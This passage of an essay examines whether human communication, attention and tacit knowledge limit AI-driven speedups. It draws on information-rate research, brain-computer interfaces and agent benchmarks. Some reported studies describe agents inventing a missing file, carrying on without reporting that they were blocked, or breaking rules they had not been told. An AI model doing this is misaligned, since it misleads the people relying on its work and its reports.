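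The sceptics also argue from history that physics has been relatively stagnant since about 1950, with progress coming mainly from large, expensive experiments. This is despite there being far more scientists now than in the early twentieth century, and a much larger share of humanity having the chance to become one. This is weak evidence about AGI, because adding more people of the same ability is different from increasing ability, and the earlier discoveries may have been easier.

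Amodei draws the opposite lesson from biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, and many could have been made sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Such examples are easier to find in hindsight, and they leave out discoveries that were impossible until the right instrument existed, but they do show that at least some long delays in biology happened because nobody had thought of the idea. Amodei therefore expects the other limits to restrict intelligence heavily at first, and then less as it finds ways around them, such as replacing animal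 experiments with experiments on cells.

### Adoption and institutions

Even a finished invention has no effect until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they divide the process into four stages: invention, the development of useful products, adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, in which organisations, laws and norms change to fit. Jotwell gives an example from law, where a new language model is an invention, a better research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

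Radiology is a common example. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. This is good evidence against his prediction, which he has since withdrawn, but it doesn't show what slowed AI's impact. The models may not have been able to do the whole job, or patients may have wanted more scans.

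*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that diffusion is slow, especially where safety is critical, but criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for using this to play down AI's impact. The disagreement may be narrower than the titles suggest. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes a later interview in which Narayanan predicted that chief executives would leave most or all big decisions to AI advisers. Such a firm could be close to Patel's, with a human at the top who approves what the AI proposes.

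In February 2026, Amodei described to Patel how a large company adopts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and nearly every step involved one person informing or persuading another. The lawyers have to approve it, and so do the people responsible for security and compliance. Leaders who don't follow AI closely have to understand why it is worth spending, say, $50 million, then explain this to people two levels below them and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Individual developers and startups adopt the same product months sooner. Anthropic's revenue still grew about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and Amodei described adoption as fast, "but not infinitely fast".

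Amodei was replying to Patel's suggestion that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when the model can't do the job. Patel argued that a new AI worker can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and that an employer can hire copies of one that has already proved itself. People are much harder to hire, yet companies hire them all the time. After hearing Amodei's account, Patel conceded only "a slight slowdown". His comparison with hiring is a good reason to doubt that onboarding explains most of the gap. But companies already have contracts, references and managers for human employees, and they still have to work out the equivalents for AI. Each firm has to do much of that work only once, so if Amodei is right about the delays, they should get shorter with the second and third product.

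Trust depends only partly on communication. An AI system could present the results of 10,000 tests in an afternoon, but it would need five years of operation to show that it can run that long without a serious failure. Political will depends on communication even less. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* points out that people have had creative ideas for fixing American health care and defence procurement for decades. People who profit from the present arrangements could understand a better plan perfectly and still vote against it. An AGI might find a compromise that nobody had thought of, though it would have to learn what each side would accept.

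### How much would have to be automated?

If some of these tasks stay slow, their effect on growth depends on whether everything else has to wait for them. Tamay Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist, debated this in *The Great Inflection* in 2023. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual annual rate, about 20% instead of 2%, for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance if AI could do most or all human tasks, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20%.

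Clancy used a model in which innovation requires every one of a large number of tasks. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half take as long as before unless the people they replace learn to help with them. In that case, each remaining task has twice as many workers, and innovation takes half the time. By the same logic, a tenfold speedup requires machines to do 90% of the tasks. The remaining human work, including instructing the machines and checking the results, would have to fit into a tenth of the original effort. Clancy adds that ideas keep getting harder to find. If that makes each task take 1% more work every year, automating 1% of the tasks a year only keeps growth steady, which is roughly what he thinks happened in the twentieth century.

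Besiroglu thought this too rigid. He argued that with 75% of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers might do as much good as doubling all human inputs, and that chips are easy to multiply. The remaining tasks would become more valuable, so investors would concentrate on automating them. Clancy replied that the same incentive existed throughout the last century, when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators without speeding up growth. Besiroglu answered that earlier machines automated small pieces of production and required expensive changes everywhere else, whereas an AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once.

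That answer assumes the AI fits into a firm without much explanation, and the two sides of the communication debate disagree about whether it would. It also leaves open when such an AI will exist. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil appeared on a 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast whose first chapter is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

### Which input would you double?

Amodei's example of planes and pilots suggests finding the limit in a given case by asking which input would raise output most if doubled. Suppose the director's firm wants to develop a new coating and build a factory to make it. The project takes 600 days, and its stages run one after another.

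| Stage | Days | Length of project if this stage were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' work | 10 | 595 |
| People's instructions, answers and review | 20 | 590 |
| Laboratory tests | 120 | 540 |
| Regulator's approval | 90 | 555 |
| Building the factory | 360 | 420 |

Construction is the limit here. If the firm rented an existing factory instead, the tests would be the limit. Human communication matters twice as much as the AI's speed, but neither matters much. The answer is different for the board deck, because it needs no tests or construction and the director's time takes up most of the 90 minutes.

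However, doubling the AI's speed isn't the same as doubling its intelligence. A system that thought no faster but needed half as many tests would save 60 days instead of five. Similarly, doubling the number of incubators wouldn't make cells grow faster, but a laboratory that could use them all would complete twice as many experiments in a year. Anyone applying the test therefore has to specify what is doubled and count the time saved in every stage.

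It can also distinguish between the two economies in the example based on Restrepo's model. Suppose both have a million units of compute. Where only people can make decisions, doubling either the number of people or the compute raises output by 41%. Once AI can make decisions, doubling the compute raises output by almost 100%, and doubling the number of people raises it by 0.04%. A firm could try something similar by giving some teams an extra manager to answer the agents' questions and review their work, and giving other teams twice as much compute. If the teams with the extra manager got more done, human attention would still be the tighter limit there.

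## How fast people can give and take in information

When human attention limits a job, the delay depends partly on how fast a person can give and take in information. Researchers have measured this for speech, typing, reading and games, and most results fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things.

### Speech

The best-known figure for speech is about 39 bits a second, from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which compared 17 languages. Speakers read aloud 15 passages translated into their own language, according to a news report quoted in Behind the Black's *The bit rate of human languages*. The researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, which ranges from 5 to 8 bits (CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech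 rates*). People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the totals are nearly equal. To reach 39 bits a second, a speaker needs almost eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

The better a listener can predict a syllable, the less information it carries. If "York" always followed "New", hearing "York" would add nothing. Kamper (2026) gives this example in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* and notes that Coupé and colleagues took only the preceding syllable into account. Kamper estimated the information rate of English audiobooks using language models that use much more of the earlier text. The estimate was 27.5 bits a second with a small model trained on spelled-out words and 25.3 with a much larger one. The larger model's estimate was lower because it predicted the text better.

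Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, did something similar with unscripted English conversation. Their model predicted each word from roughly the last half-minute of talk, and they estimated 4 bits a word and 13 bits a second. That works out to 196 words a minute, faster than the audiobook readers' 163 or so, but with less than half as much information in each word. The words presumably carry less information partly because conversation is full of filler. More than a tenth of them carried less than half a bit.

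So the rate depends on the listener as well as on how fast the speaker talks. Bergey and DeDeo note that a human listener who can see gestures may predict better than their model did, which would make the true rate lower than 13 bits per second. The rate may also be lower for an AI system that knows the finance director well, because it can better predict what the director will say.

Loosmore's ceiling on leverage depends on which figure is used. For the ten-hour report, the ceiling was 100 at 20 bits a second, but it is 65 at 13 bits a second and 195 at 39. Even these ceilings are probably too high, because all the measurements count every word, including those that give no instructions, such as "Thanks for doing this so quickly."

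### Deliberate action

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements from most of a century and concludes that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. The rate depends on how many different things a person could do in the next second that would matter to the task. A fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute types about ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

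Some of the review's examples hardly involve the hands. In one kind of competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. Specifying the scramble takes 65 bits, and a recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in 18 bits a second. In experiments where people press a key to match whichever light comes on, the rate is about 5 bits a second. The highest rates in the review, 30 to 50 bits a second, are for recognising an object in half a second. Ten bits a second is therefore a round figure for a range of rates, all far below 1,000.

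Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second. This is too high, since an elbow's position is easy to predict from where it was a tenth of a second ago, but a tenth of that would still be well above 10 bits a second.

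Paradromics also objects that researchers may count only one bit when a person tells a cat from a dog in a laboratory task, even though the person notices far more about the picture. Both objections seem fair against a claim about everything the brain does, but they matter less for delegation, because an agent learns nothing about the director's board from how she keeps her balance.

### A 10,000-word brief

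Suppose the director writes a 10,000-word brief, and an agent later sends her a report of the same length. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. The typing speed is 40 words a minute, as assumed earlier for a thousand prompts a day.

| Activity | Words a minute | Time for 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
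| Typing at an ordinary speed | 40 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Typing at an advanced typist's speed | 120 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Dictating at the pace of a clear presentation | 160 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Talking at conversational speed | 196 | 51 minutes |
| Reading silently | 238 | 42 minutes |

Zheng and Meister give a faster range for reading, 28 to 45 letters a second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute. They calculate it by multiplying the number of letters a reader takes in at each glance by the number of glances per second. The slower figure of about 20 letters a second is a safer estimate for a report that the reader has to understand. Speed readers can reach 700 words a minute, but they understand less.

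The speaking times leave out corrections and assume that the director is speaking her first language. People speak more slowly in a second language and pronounce words more fully, which spreads the same information over more syllables. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that these two effects together produce a very low information rate. A director who had to brief her agent in a second language would lose some of the advantage of dictating.

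### Working out what to say

The fast typist was copying and the audiobook readers had a script, but the director has to decide what she wants to say. If every 100 words of her brief take four minutes of thought, the thinking takes six hours and 40 minutes. Typing the words afterwards at 40 a minute brings the total to ten hours and 50 minutes, while dictating them at 160 a minute brings it to seven hours and 43 minutes. Dictation is four times as fast as typing, but it saves her 29% of the total time. If she can do most of her thinking while she types, it saves even less.

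There is some evidence of this in ordinary conversation. Bergey and DeDeo found that people tend to pause, draw out the previous word or say "um" before a word that is hard to predict. "Uh", "um" and "like" made up 6% of the speech they studied, and a word that followed one of them carried about 1.7 bits more information on average. These delays last only a fraction of a second, though, and explain only a small part of the variation between words. They suggest that finding a word takes time, but they don't show how long a director needs to choose a strategy. For that we have to rely mostly on everyday experience, which suggests that choosing a strategy takes much longer than typing it.

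A decision can also take a long time and carry very little information. Bergey and DeDeo imagine a teacher telling a student that he did so badly on an exam that his grade is an F. The student can easily predict the "F", but the teacher may still hesitate before saying it, because a mistake would be serious. The director only has to say yes or no to the board deck, but she needs 45 minutes to review it first, so a faster keyboard wouldn't help.

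### Telling and being told

Reading is about six times faster than ordinary typing but only one and a half times faster than dictating. Being told something saves time mostly because someone else has already composed it. The director can read in 42 minutes what might take her a day to write, and she can skip the parts she doesn't need.

An agent can also present its results in a well-designed diagram, which Loosmore claims conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than prose. This could easily be true of the information that reaches the eye, since Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. But the claim is much less likely to be true of the information a person can use, given how slow people are at every task Zheng and Meister review.

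Pictures can still save a lot of time, because the eye does some of the searching. Suppose the agent has monthly sales figures for 20 products over a year. Reading all 240 numbers would take the director about a minute, and she would have to remember them to notice a pattern. On a line chart, she might see within a second that one product's sales collapsed in August. Picking out one of 240 combinations of product and month conveys just under 8 bits, which is consistent with 10 bits a second. The chart saved her from reading the other 239 numbers, as a table would if she already knew which number she wanted.

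She has fewer ways to speed up what she tells the agent. She can circle the August figure instead of describing it, but pointing isn't an especially fast way to convey information. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people using a mouse managed between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second. She could choose between the agent's drafts with one keystroke, but she would have to look at all of them first.

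### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface picks up signals from the brain and turns them into text or movements of a cursor or robot arm. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, aims to let people be "symbiotic with AI". He explained that "we have a bandwidth problem" and "you just can't communicate through your fingers".

So far these devices are slower than fingers. Zheng and Meister mention an implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute in 2021, or 1.5 bits a second. Another, in 2023, decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second by the same calculation. Conveying the director's brief would take more than nine hours with the first implant and two hours and 41 minutes with the second. Newer implants may well be faster, but ordinary conversation is about three times as fast as the 2023 device.

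Devices that don't need surgery are slower still. Brainfingers, a headband that moves a cursor using electrical signals from the forehead, reached only 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second in the 2026 comparison with a mouse. Even these speeds can be very valuable to somebody who can't speak or move, but the director would communicate faster by talking into a microphone.

Musk's argument is about future devices, which might read thoughts that people currently have no time to express. Zheng and Meister think people have no such store of unexpressed thoughts. They predict that even with such a device, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Their best evidence is that blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If slow hands were the problem, the turning should take much longer. Anthony Zador, another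 neuroscientist, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass".

Paradromics says these results seem to overturn the idea that people are limited by their input and output, even though the company has an obvious interest in the opposite conclusion. Its own Matt Angle accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour stay below 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks.

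Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, cautions that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. But Jiang separates how much brain activity a device records from how much a person means to say. A speech implant has to distinguish the words its user wants to send from words she is reading silently, or has thought of and rejected. More electrodes make the signal clearer, and better prediction leaves her fewer words to select, but she still has to form the message and confirm it, so Jiang expects the gains to level off. This prediction rests on argument rather than measurement, but it fits what we know about composing a brief.

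An implant might help more by detecting things the director never tries to say. Jiang lists error signals, attention and emotion among the states that a device could read. An agent might detect that a slide annoyed her before she had worked out why, which would avoid some of the difficulty of putting tacit knowledge into words. But the agent would still have to ask before deleting the slide, or at least give her a chance to object, because annoyance isn't an instruction to delete it.

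### Pointing to an archive

All these rates measure what a person says, types or selects. But the director could also tell her agent, "Read everything on the finance drive," which takes about two seconds to say. Suppose the drive holds 10,000 documents of 1,000 words each. Reading them aloud at 160 words a minute would take her 26 weeks at 40 hours a week. At one bit per letter and five letters per word, the documents contain 50 million bits. A programmer who gives an agent access to a code base does much the same thing. The number of bits a person utters may therefore be a poor measure of how much a system can learn from her.

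Ordinary words work like this too. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook that the speaker and the listener share. Somebody who says "car" doesn't have to describe a box on four wheels, because the listener already knows what a car is. A speaker and a listener can also build a codebook as they talk. In an experiment Xie and Alanwar cite, people repeatedly described the same abstract figures to each other. They first described one figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but after several rounds they only needed to say "the ice skater".

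This refutes a simple argument for a communication limit, which is that people convey about 10 bits a second and a big project involves millions of bits, so explaining it must take days or months. It is consistent with the limit from information theory, because the sentence about the finance drive contains perhaps 25 bits and the rest is side information, which that limit already allows for. People wrote those documents at human speed, but for other reasons, and the director doesn't have to spend that time again.

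Pointing works only if both sides understand the pointer the same way. Xie and Alanwar report a study of 100 people that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin". Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. If people differ that much about common nouns, the director and her agent could easily differ about "the usual format" or "a cautious forecast", and she might not find out until she reviewed the deck.

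Pointing to a document also works only if it contains the needed information. Ten million words about the firm's finances may not include the client's reason for cancelling, or a preference that the director hasn't formed yet. Even when the right document exists, she has to remember it and be allowed to share it. If the file belongs to the legal department, she may have to wait a week for permission before saying her two-second sentence.

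## How much a system can find out or infer without being told

Telling an agent to read everything on the finance drive saves the director time only if the agent can find or infer what it needs from the files. Researchers have tested this by giving AI systems incomplete instructions, and in one case none. The results vary greatly, mainly because the systems were missing different kinds of information.

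### Longer inputs, longer outputs

For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied a million exchanges from August 2025 in which businesses' own software sent requests to Anthropic's Claude models. They grouped the exchanges by type of task and compared average input and output lengths. Across tasks, 1% more input went with about 0.38% more output. By this formula, doubling the input goes with about 30% more output (2<sup>0.38</sup> is about 1.3), and doubling the output goes with about six times the input.

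Appel and colleagues use output length as a rough measure of how complex a task is. For example, answering questions about a shop's goods needs short outputs, while designing experiments needs long ones. Customers pay for both input and output text, so they have a reason to send only as much context as the task needs. Appel and colleagues infer that access to information may limit complex uses of AI more than the models' ability does. They contrast restructuring part of a program, where all the code is in one place, with planning how to sell to an important client, where some of the necessary knowledge is in salespeople's heads.

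They may be right, but a correlation between lengths is weak evidence for it. A difficult question about a 200-page contract might have a one-word answer. Some of the exchanges came from the middle of longer sessions, where the input probably included everything said so far, needed or not. Appel and colleagues also mention that some models handle long inputs badly, which could produce the same pattern. The biggest problem is that nobody gave a model the same task with more and less context, or gave a stronger and a weaker model the same context, so the data can't show whether context or model strength matters more.

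### The same task with less context

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-5 performs with less detailed prompts. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. For this test, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context.

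Some of the information GPT-5 lacked was in the files, so a model that read them better could have found it. An employer's unstated formatting preferences might not have been recorded anywhere. The test doesn't separate failures to find available information from cases where the information was missing. GPT-5 is also now more than a year old.

Comparing people of roughly equal intelligence gives some idea of how much context helps. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, timed people fixing five real issues from an internal code repository. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained the code. That gap is very large, though five issues is a tiny sample and the contractors may have been less skilled as well as less familiar with the code.

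However, the same result can support the view that intelligence is enough. The contractors presumably finished eventually because most of the knowledge they lacked was in the repository. If a job takes a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 90, the contractor probably spends most of the extra time learning how the code works. An agent could read the same files in a minute or two.

### Leaving out a detail that matters

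*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested which details agents can do without by removing one or two from each of 100 tasks that involve using several software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had completed all the original tasks at least once in three attempts. With details removed, it completed 47% of them, or 78% if it could ask a simulated user questions.

The drop in performance depended on what was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 still completed 92% of the tasks that lacked background knowledge, such as the meaning of some jargon, though there seem to have been only about a dozen of these. It completed 37% of the tasks that lacked a specific requirement, such as a threshold or a time limit, and 41% of those that lacked the source of the data. This fits the distinction between laws and particulars. A model trained on most of the Internet can usually infer what a piece of jargon means, but it cannot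 infer that "top customers" means those who spent over $40,000.

Newer models have the same difficulty. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 19.4% when essential context was missing, and 12.5% when the goal was missing. When the instructions left out constraints, such as which files were off limits, agents finished the work as often as before, but they broke a rule in every run they finished, so none of the runs succeeded.

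That zero is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers gave the agents tools that could break the rules and judged them by rules they hadn't seen. No amount of intelligence would let an agent obey an arbitrary rule it has no evidence of, although a cautious agent might ask before opening a file of passwords.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Another AI system played people of different ages and backgrounds and rewrote 74 requests for web tasks in their words. Average task completion fell from 69% to 44%. Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its score, and the models that did best on the original requests lost about as large a share as the others. Missing information explains only part of the drop. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the model tried to do what the user asked for and got something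 wrong. In another 11%, it stopped because the user had asked it to, and the scoring counted this as a failure.

Agents that write research reports also do worse when a question is vague. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found that scores often fell when the researchers omitted or obscured just one key detail. Leaving out the user's preferences usually lowered scores less. The agents that scored highest on complete questions generally lost more points on incomplete ones.

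These tests show that some details are hard to do without, but they don't measure how often ordinary requests lack them. Pu and colleagues looked for details that were essential and hard to guess, and that choice explains some of the drop. In GDPval, which is meant to represent ordinary professional work, experts rated only about 8% of the original tasks as underspecified. But GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on communication between people, and instructions for those tasks are probably the least complete.

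### Four kinds of missing information

A system might lack a fact for different reasons. Someone may have recorded it where the system hasn't looked, or the system may be able to infer it from other evidence. A person may know it and be able to answer a question about it, or nobody may have decided it yet.

| Information | Example from the board deck | How the system can get it | What greater intelligence adds |
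|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Last month's cash balance | Search the files | Better searches, and better judgement about which of two conflicting records is right |
| Inferable | The chairman's dislike of pie charts, if every old deck avoids them | Reason from the evidence | Needs less evidence |
| Obtainable by asking | Why the client cancelled, in a conversation nobody recorded | Ask the director | Notices the gap and asks a better question, but can't supply the answer |
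| Not yet decided | Whether to propose closing the Leeds office | Wait for someone to decide | Can set out the options, but the decision still takes a person's time |

People can move information from one row to another. If the director had recorded her conversation with the client, for example, the agent could look up the reason instead of asking. A more intelligent system can also infer some things that a weaker one would have to ask about.

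### Finding what someone recorded

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how much a good record can replace explanation. AI agents translated Bun into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The port came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day. Nobody could have explained that much code to the agents in that time, but the old code served as the specification. Developers can also check a port by running both versions and comparing their behavior. This approach would have worked much less well for a new product, because the old code doesn't show what Bun's users will want next.

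Company records are usually messier. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, generated a fictional company with 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls and 2,367 documents. They first asked questions where every rule the agent needed was stated in the question or in a document. The four strongest models answered between 22 and 25 of 27 correctly when they could run code. GPT-6 Astra answered 24 with code and eight without it, so access to records doesn't help much unless a system has the tools to go through them.

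The researchers then asked about facts that were not stated in any document. One question was what discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract set it at zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, so the right answer was the maximum, 15%. To get it, an agent had to find the promise among thousands of calls, realise that it overrode the contract, and look up the tickets.

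Claude Fable 5.1 answered such questions correctly in 18 of 24 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 13, while the other four models managed at most six. They all had access to the same records, so the difference must come from the models or how they used their tools. This is fairly good evidence that greater ability helps a system find out what it hasn't been told. Even so, on two of the questions, all the agents together gave only one correct answer in 84 attempts. One of these questions was which of three renewal offers a customer had signed. The agents could have worked this out because only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. The test covers only eight questions about one fictional company, and the researchers work for Eon, which developed the test.

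Ability seems to help very little when the information an agent needs isn't available anywhere. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, includes checks for whether an agent entered exactly the right text. Agents passed 75.8% of these checks when they could read the text somewhere and 0.7% when they couldn't. There were only 18 checks where they couldn't. Agents also did worse on other checks in the tasks those 18 came from, but that explains only part of the difference.

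### Working out an unstated goal

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released them in March 2026, the best score by an AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness in September.

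A critic could reply that the goals of the games are unusually easy to infer. The designers made sure that each game contained enough clues to solve it, as Yudkowsky did with his alien message. The game also responds immediately to every move, and a wrong move does no harm outside the game. An agent can't learn the chairman's preferences the same way, by sending him 200 board decks and observing his reactions.

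Still, the result makes it much harder to argue that AI systems can only follow instructions. Where a system can easily experiment and observe the results, it may soon need very little explanation. Programming is often like this, because an agent can run its code hundreds of times before anyone looks at it. A company could extend this approach to other work by building a good simulation, but someone would have to include enough detail about the company for the results to be useful.

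### Noticing the gap and asking

If a fact is neither recorded nor inferable, an agent first has to notice that it is missing. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers deleted every fact the agents needed. Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, and Claude Fable in six of eight. Claude Sonnet reported it in only two and carried on regardless in the other six. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, reported being blocked once and invented the missing file three times. GPT-5 carried on in all eight trials. The samples are tiny, but the large differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to improve how agents respond to missing facts.

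Vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase like "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the phrase could make it more obvious that something was missing. The director's request for "the usual format" could easily cause the same problem.

Agents also ask too rarely, and often about the wrong things. In three of the four harnesses that Huang and colleagues tested, agents asked for clarification in about one run in ten. The researchers didn't answer these questions, but they estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, success with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. Success with missing constraints would have risen from zero to only 3.2%, because the agents seldom suspected there was a rule to ask about. Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the agents' questions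 were about a requirement the user had left out.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) compares people and AI agents that had to build a system for a simulated client. In a typical attempt, the people went back to the client more than 20 times, while the agents tended to ask their questions first and then build. Going back makes sense, because many questions occur to people only after they have started. But someone directing ten agents wouldn't want each of them to interrupt 20 times.

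Agents can already adjust how much they ask to the user's availability, to some extent. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some trials that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, and in others that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only if necessary. It asked the attentive user 266 questions and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its score by 26 percentage points with the attentive user and 17 with the executive, so it got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions. A more intelligent agent might need considerably fewer questions for the same benefit, down to the minimum set by information theory.

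### Watching, remembering and learning on the job

An agent can also learn by watching. If the director deletes the pie charts from three drafts in a row, the agent can stop making them without being told. Watching takes none of her time, but it doesn't always reveal her reasons. She may dislike pie charts in general, or those three may have had too many slices. The agent also doesn't see what she does in meetings or on paper.

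All of this is much more useful if the agent remembers it. Patel, who imagined firms made of AI copies, argued in 2025 that a major reason AI systems couldn't yet replace most office workers was that they didn't retain what they learned. A new employee may be nearly useless for months, then become valuable by building up context and learning from mistakes. But a model starts each session with the same abilities, no matter how often people have corrected it.

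*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, makes a similar argument, and says that models do everything "in their first hour on the job". A programmer who finishes one part of a large project understands the rest a little better afterward, but this benefit is lost if a separate agent does that part and then forgets it. A model can keep recent text in its context window, which holds everything it can take into account at once. According to the essay, though, this probably couldn't replace learning on a large project, because longer windows are very expensive.

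Some of the essay's claims now look too pessimistic. The essay cited models' failure to solve ARC-AGI's earlier visual puzzles as a reason to doubt that they could learn new ideas from a few examples, but the ARC Prize Foundation has since verified scores of about 98% on the original set. The essay also put the longest software tasks models could complete at about two hours of human work, while METR's 2026 estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Those tasks need little outside context, but a system must keep track of a lot to finish one that takes a person 16 hours.

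Managing context better also seems to make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% on the same day with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

Agents can also keep written notes from one job to the next, as some did in Park and colleagues' study. But notes hold only what someone has put into words, so they leave out much of the director's tacit knowledge. A description of a person may also include little about what she wants on a particular occasion. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, it didn't make up for the vaguer request.

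Patel's central point was still true of the underlying networks in March 2026, when Liang wrote that no current system updated them during a task. If developers solve this, one idea is to have AI systems work as apprentices in every occupation and then combine what they learn into a single model. *35 Thoughts* points out that this may be difficult, because an accountant's apprentice and a therapist's will have changed in different ways, and both will have learned their clients' secrets. The director's firm would avoid that problem because it would only need its own agent to learn from its own work, and she would then have less to explain each month. The first few decks would still take a lot of her time, as they would with a human assistant.

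### What nobody has decided yet

The director can't tell her agent whether she wants to propose closing the Leeds office if she hasn't decided. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people usually can't say in advance everything that might matter to them, so a request may be incomplete even for an assistant that could carry out any version of it. A more intelligent system might predict what she would choose after thinking about it, and could act on that prediction when she can easily reverse the result, as with the colour of a chart. She would presumably want to think through the Leeds decision herself, and her choice might depend on how the agent presented the options.

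People make many of these decisions when they review the result, and this takes time even if the work is good. Patwardhan and colleagues give some idea of how much. The professionals in GDPval took 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 took about four and a half, which makes it 90 times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the result, and preferred it to the professional's work only 39% of the time. If an expert tries GPT-5 once and redoes the work whenever the result is worse, the average time is

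4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

so the speedup is only 1.12. Asking GPT-5 to try again until it succeeds raises this to 1.39. Even if it succeeded every time, the expert would still need 109 minutes for the review, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that this caps the speedup at about 3.6.

These estimates are probably too low for a director who uses an AI system regularly. The experts were assessing each task for the first time, while she would already know what she had asked for. The calculation also treats any result that doesn't beat the professional's as useless, although experts most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker. Models have also improved since. If experts preferred the model's work 78% of the time, one attempt would give a speedup of 2.0 with the same review time. But newer models don't always save time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026)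 timed experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7, including setup, review and correction. On some tasks, these experts could take longer than experts without AI.

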